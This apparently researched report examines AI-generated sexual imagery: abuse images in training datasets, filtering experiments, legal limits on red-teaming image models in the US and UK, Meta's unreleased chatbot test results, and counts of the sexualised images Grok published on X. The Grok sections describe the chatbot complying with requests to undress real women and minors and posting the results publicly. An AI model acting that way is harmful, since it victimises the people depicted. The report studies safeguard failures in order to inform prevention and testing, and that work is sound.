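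Even known images are difficult to find in a very large collection. In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data before training its models and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports in 2024. The head of NCMEC's reporting hotline called the new number "really an outlier", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all the reports concerned known images of real victims.

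In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it had flagged. The other 99.60% were false positives. Amazon withdrew those reports and added further filtering. The letter does not give the number of images scanned. If it was 10 billion, the false-alarm rate was only about 1 in 9,100, which would be excellent for a classifier. False positives still outnumbered confirmed items by 250 to 1 because abuse images were so rare in the data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's remark that PhotoDNA had never caused a flood of false positives evidently does not apply to every use of hash matching.

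### Abuse images in training data

Amazon was looking for a problem that researchers had exposed in 2023 in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion images and captions collected from the web. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how the researchers searched it for known abuse images, mainly with PhotoDNA and similar tools, without viewing the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. CKPGToday's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023) reported that the researchers found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images.

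That is less than one image in a million, but it is probably an undercount because hash matching can't find abuse images that nobody has recorded. Amazon's 4,376 is probably an undercount for the same reason. The researchers reported the web addresses so that the source images could be removed, but anyone who had already downloaded the dataset still had a copy, and no central authority could recall it.

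OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have since pledged to follow measures recommended by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, which include keeping pictures of children out of datasets with adult sexual content. Amazon joined in April 2024. Developers can exclude websites known to host abuse and check the remaining images with hash lists and classifiers. Runway, a video-generation company, goes further in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, where it states that it aims not to train on sexual content involving adults or children.

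Stable Diffusion 2 shows how hard that is to achieve. Its developers removed the training images that a filter had scored as most likely to be sexual, but other researchers found that the model could still generate explicit pictures. An earlier team removed every picture of a person from its training data and could not get the model to produce people at all, a limitation few users would want in a general image tool.

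### Combining concepts learned separately

Removing every abuse image from the training data may not be enough, because a model that has learned separately what children look like and what sexual images look like may be able to combine the two. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless concepts. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but included no blond person in glasses. Once the models had seen enough of each, they could generate blond people in glasses. If a similar minimum exists for children and sexual content, removing most of the material might be enough, but nobody knows what that minimum would be.

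Creţu and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained models on two collections, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34.3 million, before and after removing pictures of children with an automatic detector. The detector missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger one. The researchers then tried to generate a child wearing glasses, using the glasses as a stand-in for sexual content, and asked human raters to assess the results.

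If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

After filtering, the researchers needed 12 attempts with the smaller model and 9 with the larger one to have a 95% chance of success, so roughly 23% and 30% of single attempts worked. Filtering removed around nine in ten pictures of children, but it reduced the success rate by far less than that might suggest. The larger model was easier to misuse, and commercial developers train on far more images than were used for either model.

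The filtered models also drew older children. Raters put the average age at about 15, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. That may be a benefit, but it moves the output closer to 18, where age estimators have the most trouble. Filtering also made the model trained on the larger collection worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds in that collection had contained children.

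Retraining a filtered model on more pictures of children could undo most of the protection, but ordinary chatbot users can't retrain the model. For them, the effect of a perfect filter matters more. The researchers tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. Neither its name nor any of 20 descriptions, each tried five times, produced the character. Complete removal may therefore stop ordinary prompting even though partial removal does not. But Sprigatito is a single distinctive design, and a model that can draw adults of different ages already has much of what it needs to draw someone younger.

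### Why suitable data are scarce

Researchers use glasses as a substitute because the law largely bars them from working with CSAM. Kale and colleagues explain that in the United States, the public and, in general, AI developers may not access CSAM or train models on it. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold it and train detectors on it, but may not generate it to test an image model. Police may do all three but can lack the money or expertise.

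Developers have a few narrow ways around the problem. When they find abuse images on their own platforms, they may sometimes be allowed to extract numerical summaries of them to train a detector. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on controlled data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC. Strict privacy laws cover even the ordinary pictures of children that age estimators need. People must also label the abuse images, which can cause them lasting trauma.

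Collecting images from the web instead risks including abuse material. Researchers had shared and used NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images, to build a nudity detector. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* announced that the dataset contained abuse images. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that more than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, and that over 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset.

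Without lawful data, there is no public benchmark for comparing CSAM filters, and substitutes only partly fill the gap. Mai and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether good results on a substitute predict good results on real abuse material. Glasses, one such substitute, are common and cover little of a person, so they may be easier for a model to add to a child than sexual content. The figure of 12 attempts could therefore be too low or too high for the real case, and almost nobody can lawfully check.

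A deployed chatbot also differs from a bare model in a laboratory. Each of those 12 attempts would have to get past the input and output filters, and monitoring staff might notice a dozen similar requests from one account. But the product may also have an editing tool, a permissive mode or an access route with fewer checks, none of which the laboratory model had. Estimating how often the product fails requires testing it with those features on and its filters at their actual thresholds, which normally only the developer can do before release.

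## What developers' tests before release found, and what the law lets them test

A developer that tests its whole product before release can hold it back if the results are bad, but outsiders rarely see those results. One set became public in February 2026, during New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over child safety on its platforms.

### Meta's test of a chatbot it did not release

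Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) publicized an internal red-teaming report, dated 6 June 2025, on an unreleased Meta chatbot. The chatbot's answers broke Meta's own content policies in 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crime, violent crime and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm.

NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness, cited the tests as showing that Meta's chatbots violated those policies up to 67% of the time. Meta replied that the test result was why it had never launched the product.

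These two statements don't contradict each other. McCoy's figure describes how the tested product behaved, not how often the chatbots that teenagers were using on Instagram at the time failed. Those chatbots may have had different models, instructions and filters. Meta's reply explains what happened to the tested product but doesn't show how the released ones would have scored. Nobody disputes that the product stayed unreleased, but the explanation for why comes from Meta, a company defending itself in court.

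The number of tests affects this failure rate far less than the choice of prompts does. If 66.8% is a plain share of test conversations, there were at least 184 of them, because no smaller total gives a fraction that rounds to 66.8%. With 184 independent tests, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the result. But red-teamers write prompts to provoke failures, so ordinary users would see a much lower rate. The rate also depends on Meta's written rules for its chatbots, since under more lenient rules some of the same answers would pass.

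A failure rate this high is very easy to detect, since three independent attempts would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. A thousand prompts could easily miss the rare leakage described earlier. Even a small, somewhat crude test before release therefore works well for preventing mass failure, provided that somebody with the power to stop the release acts on the result.

Testing works less well as proof that a product is safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of harmful prompts get past the safeguards, a developer needs about 300 independent tests without a single failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

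### What a published score leaves out

In OpenAI's test of its Images 2.0 tool, about 4% of the forbidden images got past both filters. The company reported the layers separately, so readers can tell how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from the model. A single figure such as Meta's 66.8% doesn't show which layer failed, which anyone trying to fix the product would need to know.

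But the 4% covers every kind of forbidden image, and the failure rate for prompts about children could be much higher if they were a small part of the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test prompts concern children, and the safeguards fail on 30 of those and 10 of the other 950. The overall failure rate would be 4%, while the rate for prompts about children would be 60%.

Readers also cannot use these numbers to rank the two companies. The companies tested different products with different prompts, and each applied its own policy. One tested its product's answers in conversation, and the other tested images. The same product will score worse if its developer writes harder prompts.

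Developers disclose even less about tests for AI-generated CSAM. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that few companies publicly discussed such red-teaming, possibly for fear of legal consequences. The Thorn principles that Meta, Microsoft and others have pledged to follow include such tests. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but its post on the subject did not explain how. A promise to test is weak evidence about a product if the company doesn't publish its methods or results.

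The New Mexico case may make companies more reluctant to share test results, or even to write them down, since a witness could cite the 66.8% figure only because Meta had run the chatbot test. *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026) reports that a jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading the public about platform safety, and that by June 2026 the state was asking for $953 million. The verdict was about the platforms, so it doesn't settle the argument over the chatbot test.

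### Why a successful test can be a crime

If Meta had been testing an image tool and the same share of 184 attempts had succeeded, its staff would have made about 123 abuse images. Testers can show directly that a product can make CSAM only by using it to make some, and the more often its safeguards fail, the more illegal material a thorough test creates.

Stopping a test at the first abuse image would limit the harm, but it would still produce that image and give only a rough idea of how often the product fails. Testers also normally save the outputs, have a second person check them and send examples to the engineers who will repair the filter. With abuse images, saving them could count as possession, and sharing them with the second checker or the engineers could count as distribution.

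US law has no general exception for good-faith tests of whether a model can generate CSAM. Mithani reported that in 2025 no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who wanted to run such tests on their models. Even NCMEC's permission to hold abuse images does not cover generating them for a test.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal scholar, concluded that some AI-generated images of this kind are legal in the United States because the constitutional right to free speech protects them. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) gives faked pornographic images of teenage girls as an example of what that right does not protect. Testers would have trouble relying on this distinction because they can't know what a prompt will produce until the model produces it.

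A later court decision narrowed the law slightly, but it does little to help testers. Prosecutors had charged a man named Anderegg with producing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, among other offences. The court dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects having obscene material in one's own home. It refused to extend that protection to production, and it let the distribution charge stand, according to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. A company that generates test images on its own servers and passes them between employees is producing and sharing them, and its offices are not a private home.

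Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, doesn't give companies immunity from federal criminal law either, as Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* points out. It also describes a company's risk of liability as clearer for images than for a chatbot's written answers.

David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming but holds back because nobody can say which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers cannot look at the errors right away, as an ordinary software team would. They have to wait for partners who may lawfully view the material to tell them what went wrong.

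### Proposals for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn's preferred remedy is a safe harbour, a short federal law that would protect companies from prosecution when they red-team their own models for CSAM. The main objection is that offenders could pose as safety staff and claim to be testing. Pfefferkorn would therefore restrict the immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. An employee with bad motives could still misuse the immunity, so the company would need to record and supervise the tests. The restriction would also exclude independent researchers unless the developer hired them.

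Other routes would be quicker but less secure. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. A president could also issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, so a company might hesitate to build a testing programme that relied on it. Private agreements between the department and individual companies are possible too, but Pfefferkorn doubts they would work for the whole industry.

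States can't remove the legal risk of testing. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but a tester there could still face federal charges.

Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) announced a bill to encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data. Removing it could make models less able to produce abuse images, but the bill would not let developers test whether a finished model still produces them.

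Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn wrote in the *New York Times* calling for immediate hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. The scandal made the need for testing more obvious, but it presumably also made lawmakers less willing to grant AI companies immunity.

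### Britain's plan to authorise testers

British law was similar at first. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025) explained that testers risked committing an offence if they inadvertently created such images. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy".

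The UK government first planned a narrow power to authorise tests of tools for generating child abuse images. In November 2025 it replaced this with a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (*Delegated powers memorandum*, 2025). The new power is meant to help improve future AI tools as well as investigate existing ones. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. It promised a group of experts to work out how to keep illegal images from leaking and how to look after the people who have to view them.

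Section 111 of the resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, allows a minister to create a defence for testers the minister has authorised, through regulations that Parliament must approve. The minister can attach conditions, make it an offence to break them, charge fees, and withdraw an authorisation. The section took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once the regulations exist and the minister has authorised that tester.

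The scheme will probably be small. AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, expects ministers to authorise "a small number of organisations" under strict conditions. It notes that most companies have so far had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Developers often release new models and change their filters or system instructions, which can make earlier test results out of date. A small scheme is easier to keep secure, but a handful of testers may not be able to keep up with these changes.

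Testing will also be voluntary unless the government goes further. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that it should be compulsory, according to The Decoder. A voluntary scheme allows companies to test but doesn't compel those that would rather not know the results.

Section 99 of the same Act gives developers a reason to test. It is an offence under that section to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, and whether a tool counts depends on how a reasonable person would view it. A developer has a defence if it can prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent, which would be hard to do without test results. A record of careful testing therefore helps the company in court, although in New Mexico a test record served as evidence against a company.

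The British defence can't protect an American company from prosecution in the United States. But an authorised British organisation could presumably test an American product and send back the failure rates without the images, which would give the developer most of the information it needs.

### What developers can test without making abuse images

The best-known substitute is to test the component abilities separately, which a developer can do without making an illegal image. Thorn reasons that a model that can draw a child and can also draw a nude adult should be assumed capable of combining them.

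For many image tools, the answer is obvious before testing. Users expect a general tool to draw children, so if it also permits adult nudity, it has both abilities. The test then shows that the model needs safeguards, but not whether they work. The test is more useful for a model whose developer has tried to remove nudity altogether. A failure to draw nude adults would be encouraging, though not conclusive given the results of the filtering experiments.

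Developers can also test a product's components separately. They can disconnect the image generator, send abusive requests to the input filter, and count how many it blocks, without producing any images. They can test an age estimator on ordinary clothed photographs, subject to privacy law, and a nudity detector on pictures of consenting adults. They may be able to have a classifier checked against real cases through NCMEC, as OpenAI did.

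Testing each layer of safeguards separately does not test the whole system. For CSAM, a developer without legal protection can measure each layer's miss rate but not how often the layers miss the same thing, and that overlap can increase the number of failures many times over.

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends that tests imitate how offenders behave, including in several languages, while staying within the law. The two aims conflict because a lawful tester has to stop at the point where an offender would generate illegal material.

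### How much the law explains

The law does limit testing, but less than a company can make it sound when citing it after a scandal. The limits are strongest for generated images of children. Testing text carries less legal risk, and Meta's exercise is evidence that a large American company was willing to test a chatbot on child sexual exploitation and record the failures. Text still carries some risk in some countries. Britain's planned testing defence covers offences that include publishing obscene articles and possessing written guidance on abusing children.

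Developers can lawfully run a test that closely resembles real abuse of adults' images. They can ask adult volunteers for permission to use ordinary photographs of them, then try to get the product to undress the volunteers in the images. Since a photograph doesn't show whether the person agreed, a product that undresses the volunteers will also undress people who never agreed. The test would miss any special protection for celebrities, whose faces the model may recognise, but most victims are not celebrities.

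The British government seems to disagree, because its memorandum lists non-consensual adult images among the things that companies could not test without "significant legal risk". That is a fair description of tests that use photographs of people who haven't been asked, but it is much less persuasive for tests that use photographs of volunteers, whose consent removes what makes the image abusive.

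Tests on adults also provide some evidence about children. Because age is hard to judge around 18, a tool that undresses a photo of a 19-year-old volunteer will probably undress photos of some 17-year-olds too. This inference is weaker for young children, whom an age estimator should recognise more easily. It is also weaker for a product that permits adult nudity, because undressing a consenting adult may not count as a failure there, and protecting children depends entirely on the age check.

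In the *New York Times* article, Pfefferkorn argued that the threat of prosecution frightens companies like xAI away from rigorous tests, but also wrote that they "can and should do more" to prevent such material. The technology blog Pixel Envy, which quotes the article in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, doubts that fear of prosecution explains xAI's conduct in particular.

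That doubt seems justified where the failure involves adults. Fear of prosecution for making CSAM could explain why a developer did not know how its image tool handled requests about children, but not why it did not know that the tool would undress a clothed woman. The developer could have found that out in an afternoon with a few volunteers.

A ban on testing also doesn't require anyone to release an untested feature. A developer that can't test whether its editing tool sexualises children can block all sexualised edits of real people, or keep nudity out of the product, until it has other evidence that the tool is safe. Either choice will lose it some users. Meta says it gave up an entire product after a bad test result, and a developer that can't get any result has at least as much reason to wait.

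## Counts of the sexualised images Grok published on X

Outsiders rarely see what a chatbot makes for its users, but one version of Grok runs as an account on X and posts its images publicly. When large numbers of people began using that account to digitally undress strangers, journalists and researchers could count the images.

### How the image tools grew and shrank

Grok has three main access routes, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Anyone on X can mention the @Grok account in a public thread, and the account replies there. X also has a private chat window called Grok on X, and xAI runs a separate Grok app and website. Pictures from the last two routes stay private unless the user shares them.

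People could make images with Grok on X from August 2024, but not through the @Grok account until March 2025. About a month later, they could also use the account to edit existing pictures. In July, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, on all three routes. It preserved people's faces better during edits, which also made the victims of sexualised edits easier to recognise.

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button opened Grok's website, where the user could alter the picture, then download it or post it on X. On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls with estimated ages of 12 to 16. X and xAI say they began investigating that day. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

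Grok's account on X published more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had published in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *New York Times*).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) links the surge to the new button. The timing fits that explanation only loosely, because the button was available for most of the nine quieter days. Pictures edited on Grok's website and then posted would also presumably appear under the user's name, not @Grok's. @Grok had been able to edit photographs since the spring. Musk's post and users copying one another may have mattered at least as much as the button.

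On 8 January (9 January in some accounts, probably because of time zones), X limited image-making through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced a block on using the account to edit real people into revealing clothing, for all users including subscribers. The company said it was also blocking the generation of such images, on the account and in Grok on X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

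The evidence about the app and website is less clear. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had stopped the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January it had extended the same measures to the app and website. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let users make sexual content in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app still undressed real people in images. By June xAI had closed the website's Imagine tab to non-paying users and limited how much they could make in its chat tab.

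### The January counts

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected about 20,000 images that the @Grok account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Bouchaud then used Gemini, Google's AI model, to classify whether each image showed a person and what the person was wearing. In 53% of the images, someone was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

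Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, although a check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The collection was not exhaustive, and Bouchaud did not extrapolate from it to everything Grok had posted.

Conger and colleagues took the total number of posts from an analytics company and ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other identified sexual images, and an image counted only if both flagged it. Journalists then reviewed a selection. At least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million total. The newspaper called its estimate conservative.

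The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, produced the highest of the main estimates. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The definition covered any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations.

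Chance in drawing the sample matters little here. With 20,000 images, it could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. Errors by the AI tool matter more. The organisation gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines two things: how many of the tool's flags are right, and how many of the sexualised images it finds. For this sample,

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all sexualised images)

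If every flag was right, a score of 95% means the tool missed about 1,370 sexualised images and the true share was 72%. If the tool missed none, about 1,240 of its flags were wrong and the true share was 59%. The total could therefore be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, assuming the tool was as accurate on these images as on its test images.

Musk sued the organisation in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust a count from one of Musk's opponents can compare it with the newspaper's. The two totals for all images, 4.6 million and 4.4 million, are consistent, since the larger covers two more days.

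Some smaller counts gave even higher percentages. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts and calculated that 85% of its images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Press reports at the time put the number of sexualised images at more than 6,000 an hour. Together, those figures imply a total of 7,000 to 8,000 images an hour, whereas the newspaper's total works out at about 20,000. Oh's collection probably contained well under half of the images the account posted, and those may have been more sexual than the rest.

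The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a sample of roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing added or removed. Because Grok may have refused some of these requests, this share of posts can't be compared directly with a share of finished images.

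Even the lowest of the main estimates is very large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, because those were sexual videos and many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear. Even if only one in twenty of the newspaper's 1.8 million images belonged on such a forum, Grok published 90,000 of them in nine days, about twice the number of videos the forum held.

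### Pictures of children

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a summary of Bouchaud's results, states that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes, so it is not the share of images that sexualised children. Bouchaud went through those roughly 400 images by hand and found that 30, or 0.15% of the whole collection, showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

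The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%. It used AI to find candidate images, and reviewers then confirmed that the person shown was clearly under 18. The same share of 4.6 million images would be about 23,000. Because this estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The true number may well be higher than 23,000, because the reviewers left out anyone who might have been an adult and the AI search must have missed some children. But the definition includes swimwear, so 23,000 is not an estimate of how many images a court would treat as CSAM. The wider definition and the later dates probably explain part of the gap between 101 and Bouchaud's 30.

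Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, at least a week after they were posted. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the picture.

### After the restrictions

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of its sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The decline began before X announced its block on revealing edits on 14 January, so the measures that xAI says it applied to the Grok account on 8 January are a more likely cause.

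Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall was due to better filters, because the group of people asking for images also changed that week. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction to subscribers and made virtually all of them afterwards. Some of the earlier users may also have lost interest once the craze passed.

The most careful count covers the weeks after these changes. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2,039,067 public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. X had refused their request for research access under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they used ten accounts of their own to visit the @Grok account's replies page at random times and save the latest conversations. They concede that this probably broke X's rules.

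Grok generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model compared the request, the original picture and the result. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

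In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them gives 2.94%. The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects whether these possibly consensual cases are counted, and is not a margin of error. The wording of a request doesn't always show whether the person pictured consented, since a user could ask for an edit of a friend who had agreed.

Before the full review, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their agreement was substantial, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about whether a picture was intimate, whether it showed a real person, and whether the person was the same before and after the edit. The researchers had only one person review the 2,643 flagged conversations, to limit how many people had to look at the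 images. A stricter or more lenient reviewer could have reached a noticeably different total.

The model found about 98% of the true cases in the test of 200, and the paper concludes that it probably missed few overall. It may have missed more than that, because a single miss among the test's 100 unflagged conversations would produce the 98% figure. If one in 100 of all 47,398 unflagged conversations was a missed case, there were another 474 cases, and the real share was about 4%. One miss is far too few to establish such a rate, but it means that 3% could easily be too low.

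The confirmed cases occurred throughout the period. On most days the share was in the low single digits, and on one day it slightly exceeded 6%. X had already said publicly that it had blocked this kind of edit, so the lack of any mention of undressing in the old policy can't explain these images.

*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described images that were still online in June 2026. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found users could still generate CSAM with Grok. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026).

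### Why 3% and 65% can both be right

| Count | Period | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | About 20,000 images | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised, photorealistic people of any age or gender | 20,000 images | 65% |
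| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Intimate imagery of a real person that a user explicitly requested | 50,041 conversations with an image | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The January figures differ mostly because they include different people. If 53% of images showed someone in minimal attire and 81% of those people were women, about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's 41%. The 65% figure also includes men and children, as well as people who were fully dressed but in a sexual pose or situation.

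For February and March, Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone asked Grok for intimate imagery of a real person. This excludes some images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition treats as sexualised, such as a picture of an imaginary woman on a beach, or a photograph of a woman already wearing a bikini in which Grok changed only the background. Because they counted conversations rather than images, five edits of one photograph in a single conversation would add one case.

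A strict definition can produce a low figure even without new safeguards. In December, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated that Grok was making roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). Grok's account was publishing about 24 images a minute in the nine days before the surge. If the two figures describe the same days, about 4% of its images met Copyleaks' definition.

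The 65% and 3% figures therefore don't show how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because no study applied one definition to both periods. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the abuse was rising or falling. AI Forensics found a drop from about half to under 10%, which is better evidence of a real decline because it compares the same kind of picture at two dates.

Multiplying January's 4.6 million images by 3% would also be wrong, because people were making far fewer images by February. In late December, at least a quarter of posts mentioning @Grok asked for an image, but Grok generated one in only 2.5% of the later conversations. The two measures are not quite the same, because some requests fail, but the gap is large. Nobody can convert the 3% into a number of images without the total number of Grok's conversations in those weeks.

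### Making and publishing in one step

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person normally had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues argue that the @Grok account merged these steps into one. The photograph was already on X, the tool was part of the same site, and the account's reply was a public post.

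This removed several points at which the abuse could have stopped. A person who makes an image in private may never share it, and a platform can check an image when someone uploads it. With @Grok, there was no further check between the user receiving the picture and everyone else seeing it. The picture could also appear directly beneath the victim's own post, where friends and followers would find it. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned @Grok had not written the original post. These figures include harmless uses such as fact-checking, but they show how common it was to bring Grok into someone else's thread.

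@Grok's public replies also showed other users which requests the account would fulfil. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on their requests. When a private chatbot wrongly complies, only the person who made the request sees the reply, and they may not tell anyone.

Most of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were for changes to an existing picture. Users wanted more revealing clothing in 60.4% of conversations, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothes or more nudity in 42.2%. Three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two kinds of change. Fontana and colleagues describe this as incremental editing, in which several small alterations make an ordinary photograph sexual. Their figures only partly support this description, because a user can ask for two changes in one message. The figures do show that a filter for explicit words or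 full nudity would miss many cases.

About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women. The gender figure is reliable because the AI model identified apparent gender correctly in 99.5% of the entries that the researchers checked. The model classed 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but only 52% of the role labels checked were correct. The researchers consider 22.7% a conservative estimate because some private people probably ended up in other categories. The model may also have classed some public figures as private, so it is safer to conclude only that many victims were not famous.

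The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each. Their real totals were presumably higher, because the study covered only a sample of conversations. If X had suspended those nine accounts at the start and their owners had not returned, about a fifth of the confirmed cases would not have happened. But 669 users had only one confirmed case each, so suspending repeat offenders would have left much of the problem.

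### Refused requests and private pictures

None of these counts measures the share of forbidden requests that succeeded. Researchers who start from published images never see the requests that Grok refused, and even Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which it had produced an image. Still, ordinary leakage is unlikely to explain a surge as large as January's. If only one in ten of the 3 million sexualised images broke xAI's rules, and the safeguards let through 125 of every 10,000 forbidden requests, as in the earlier example with overlapping errors, users would have had to make 24 million forbidden requests in 11 days. That is more than five times the total number of images the account published.

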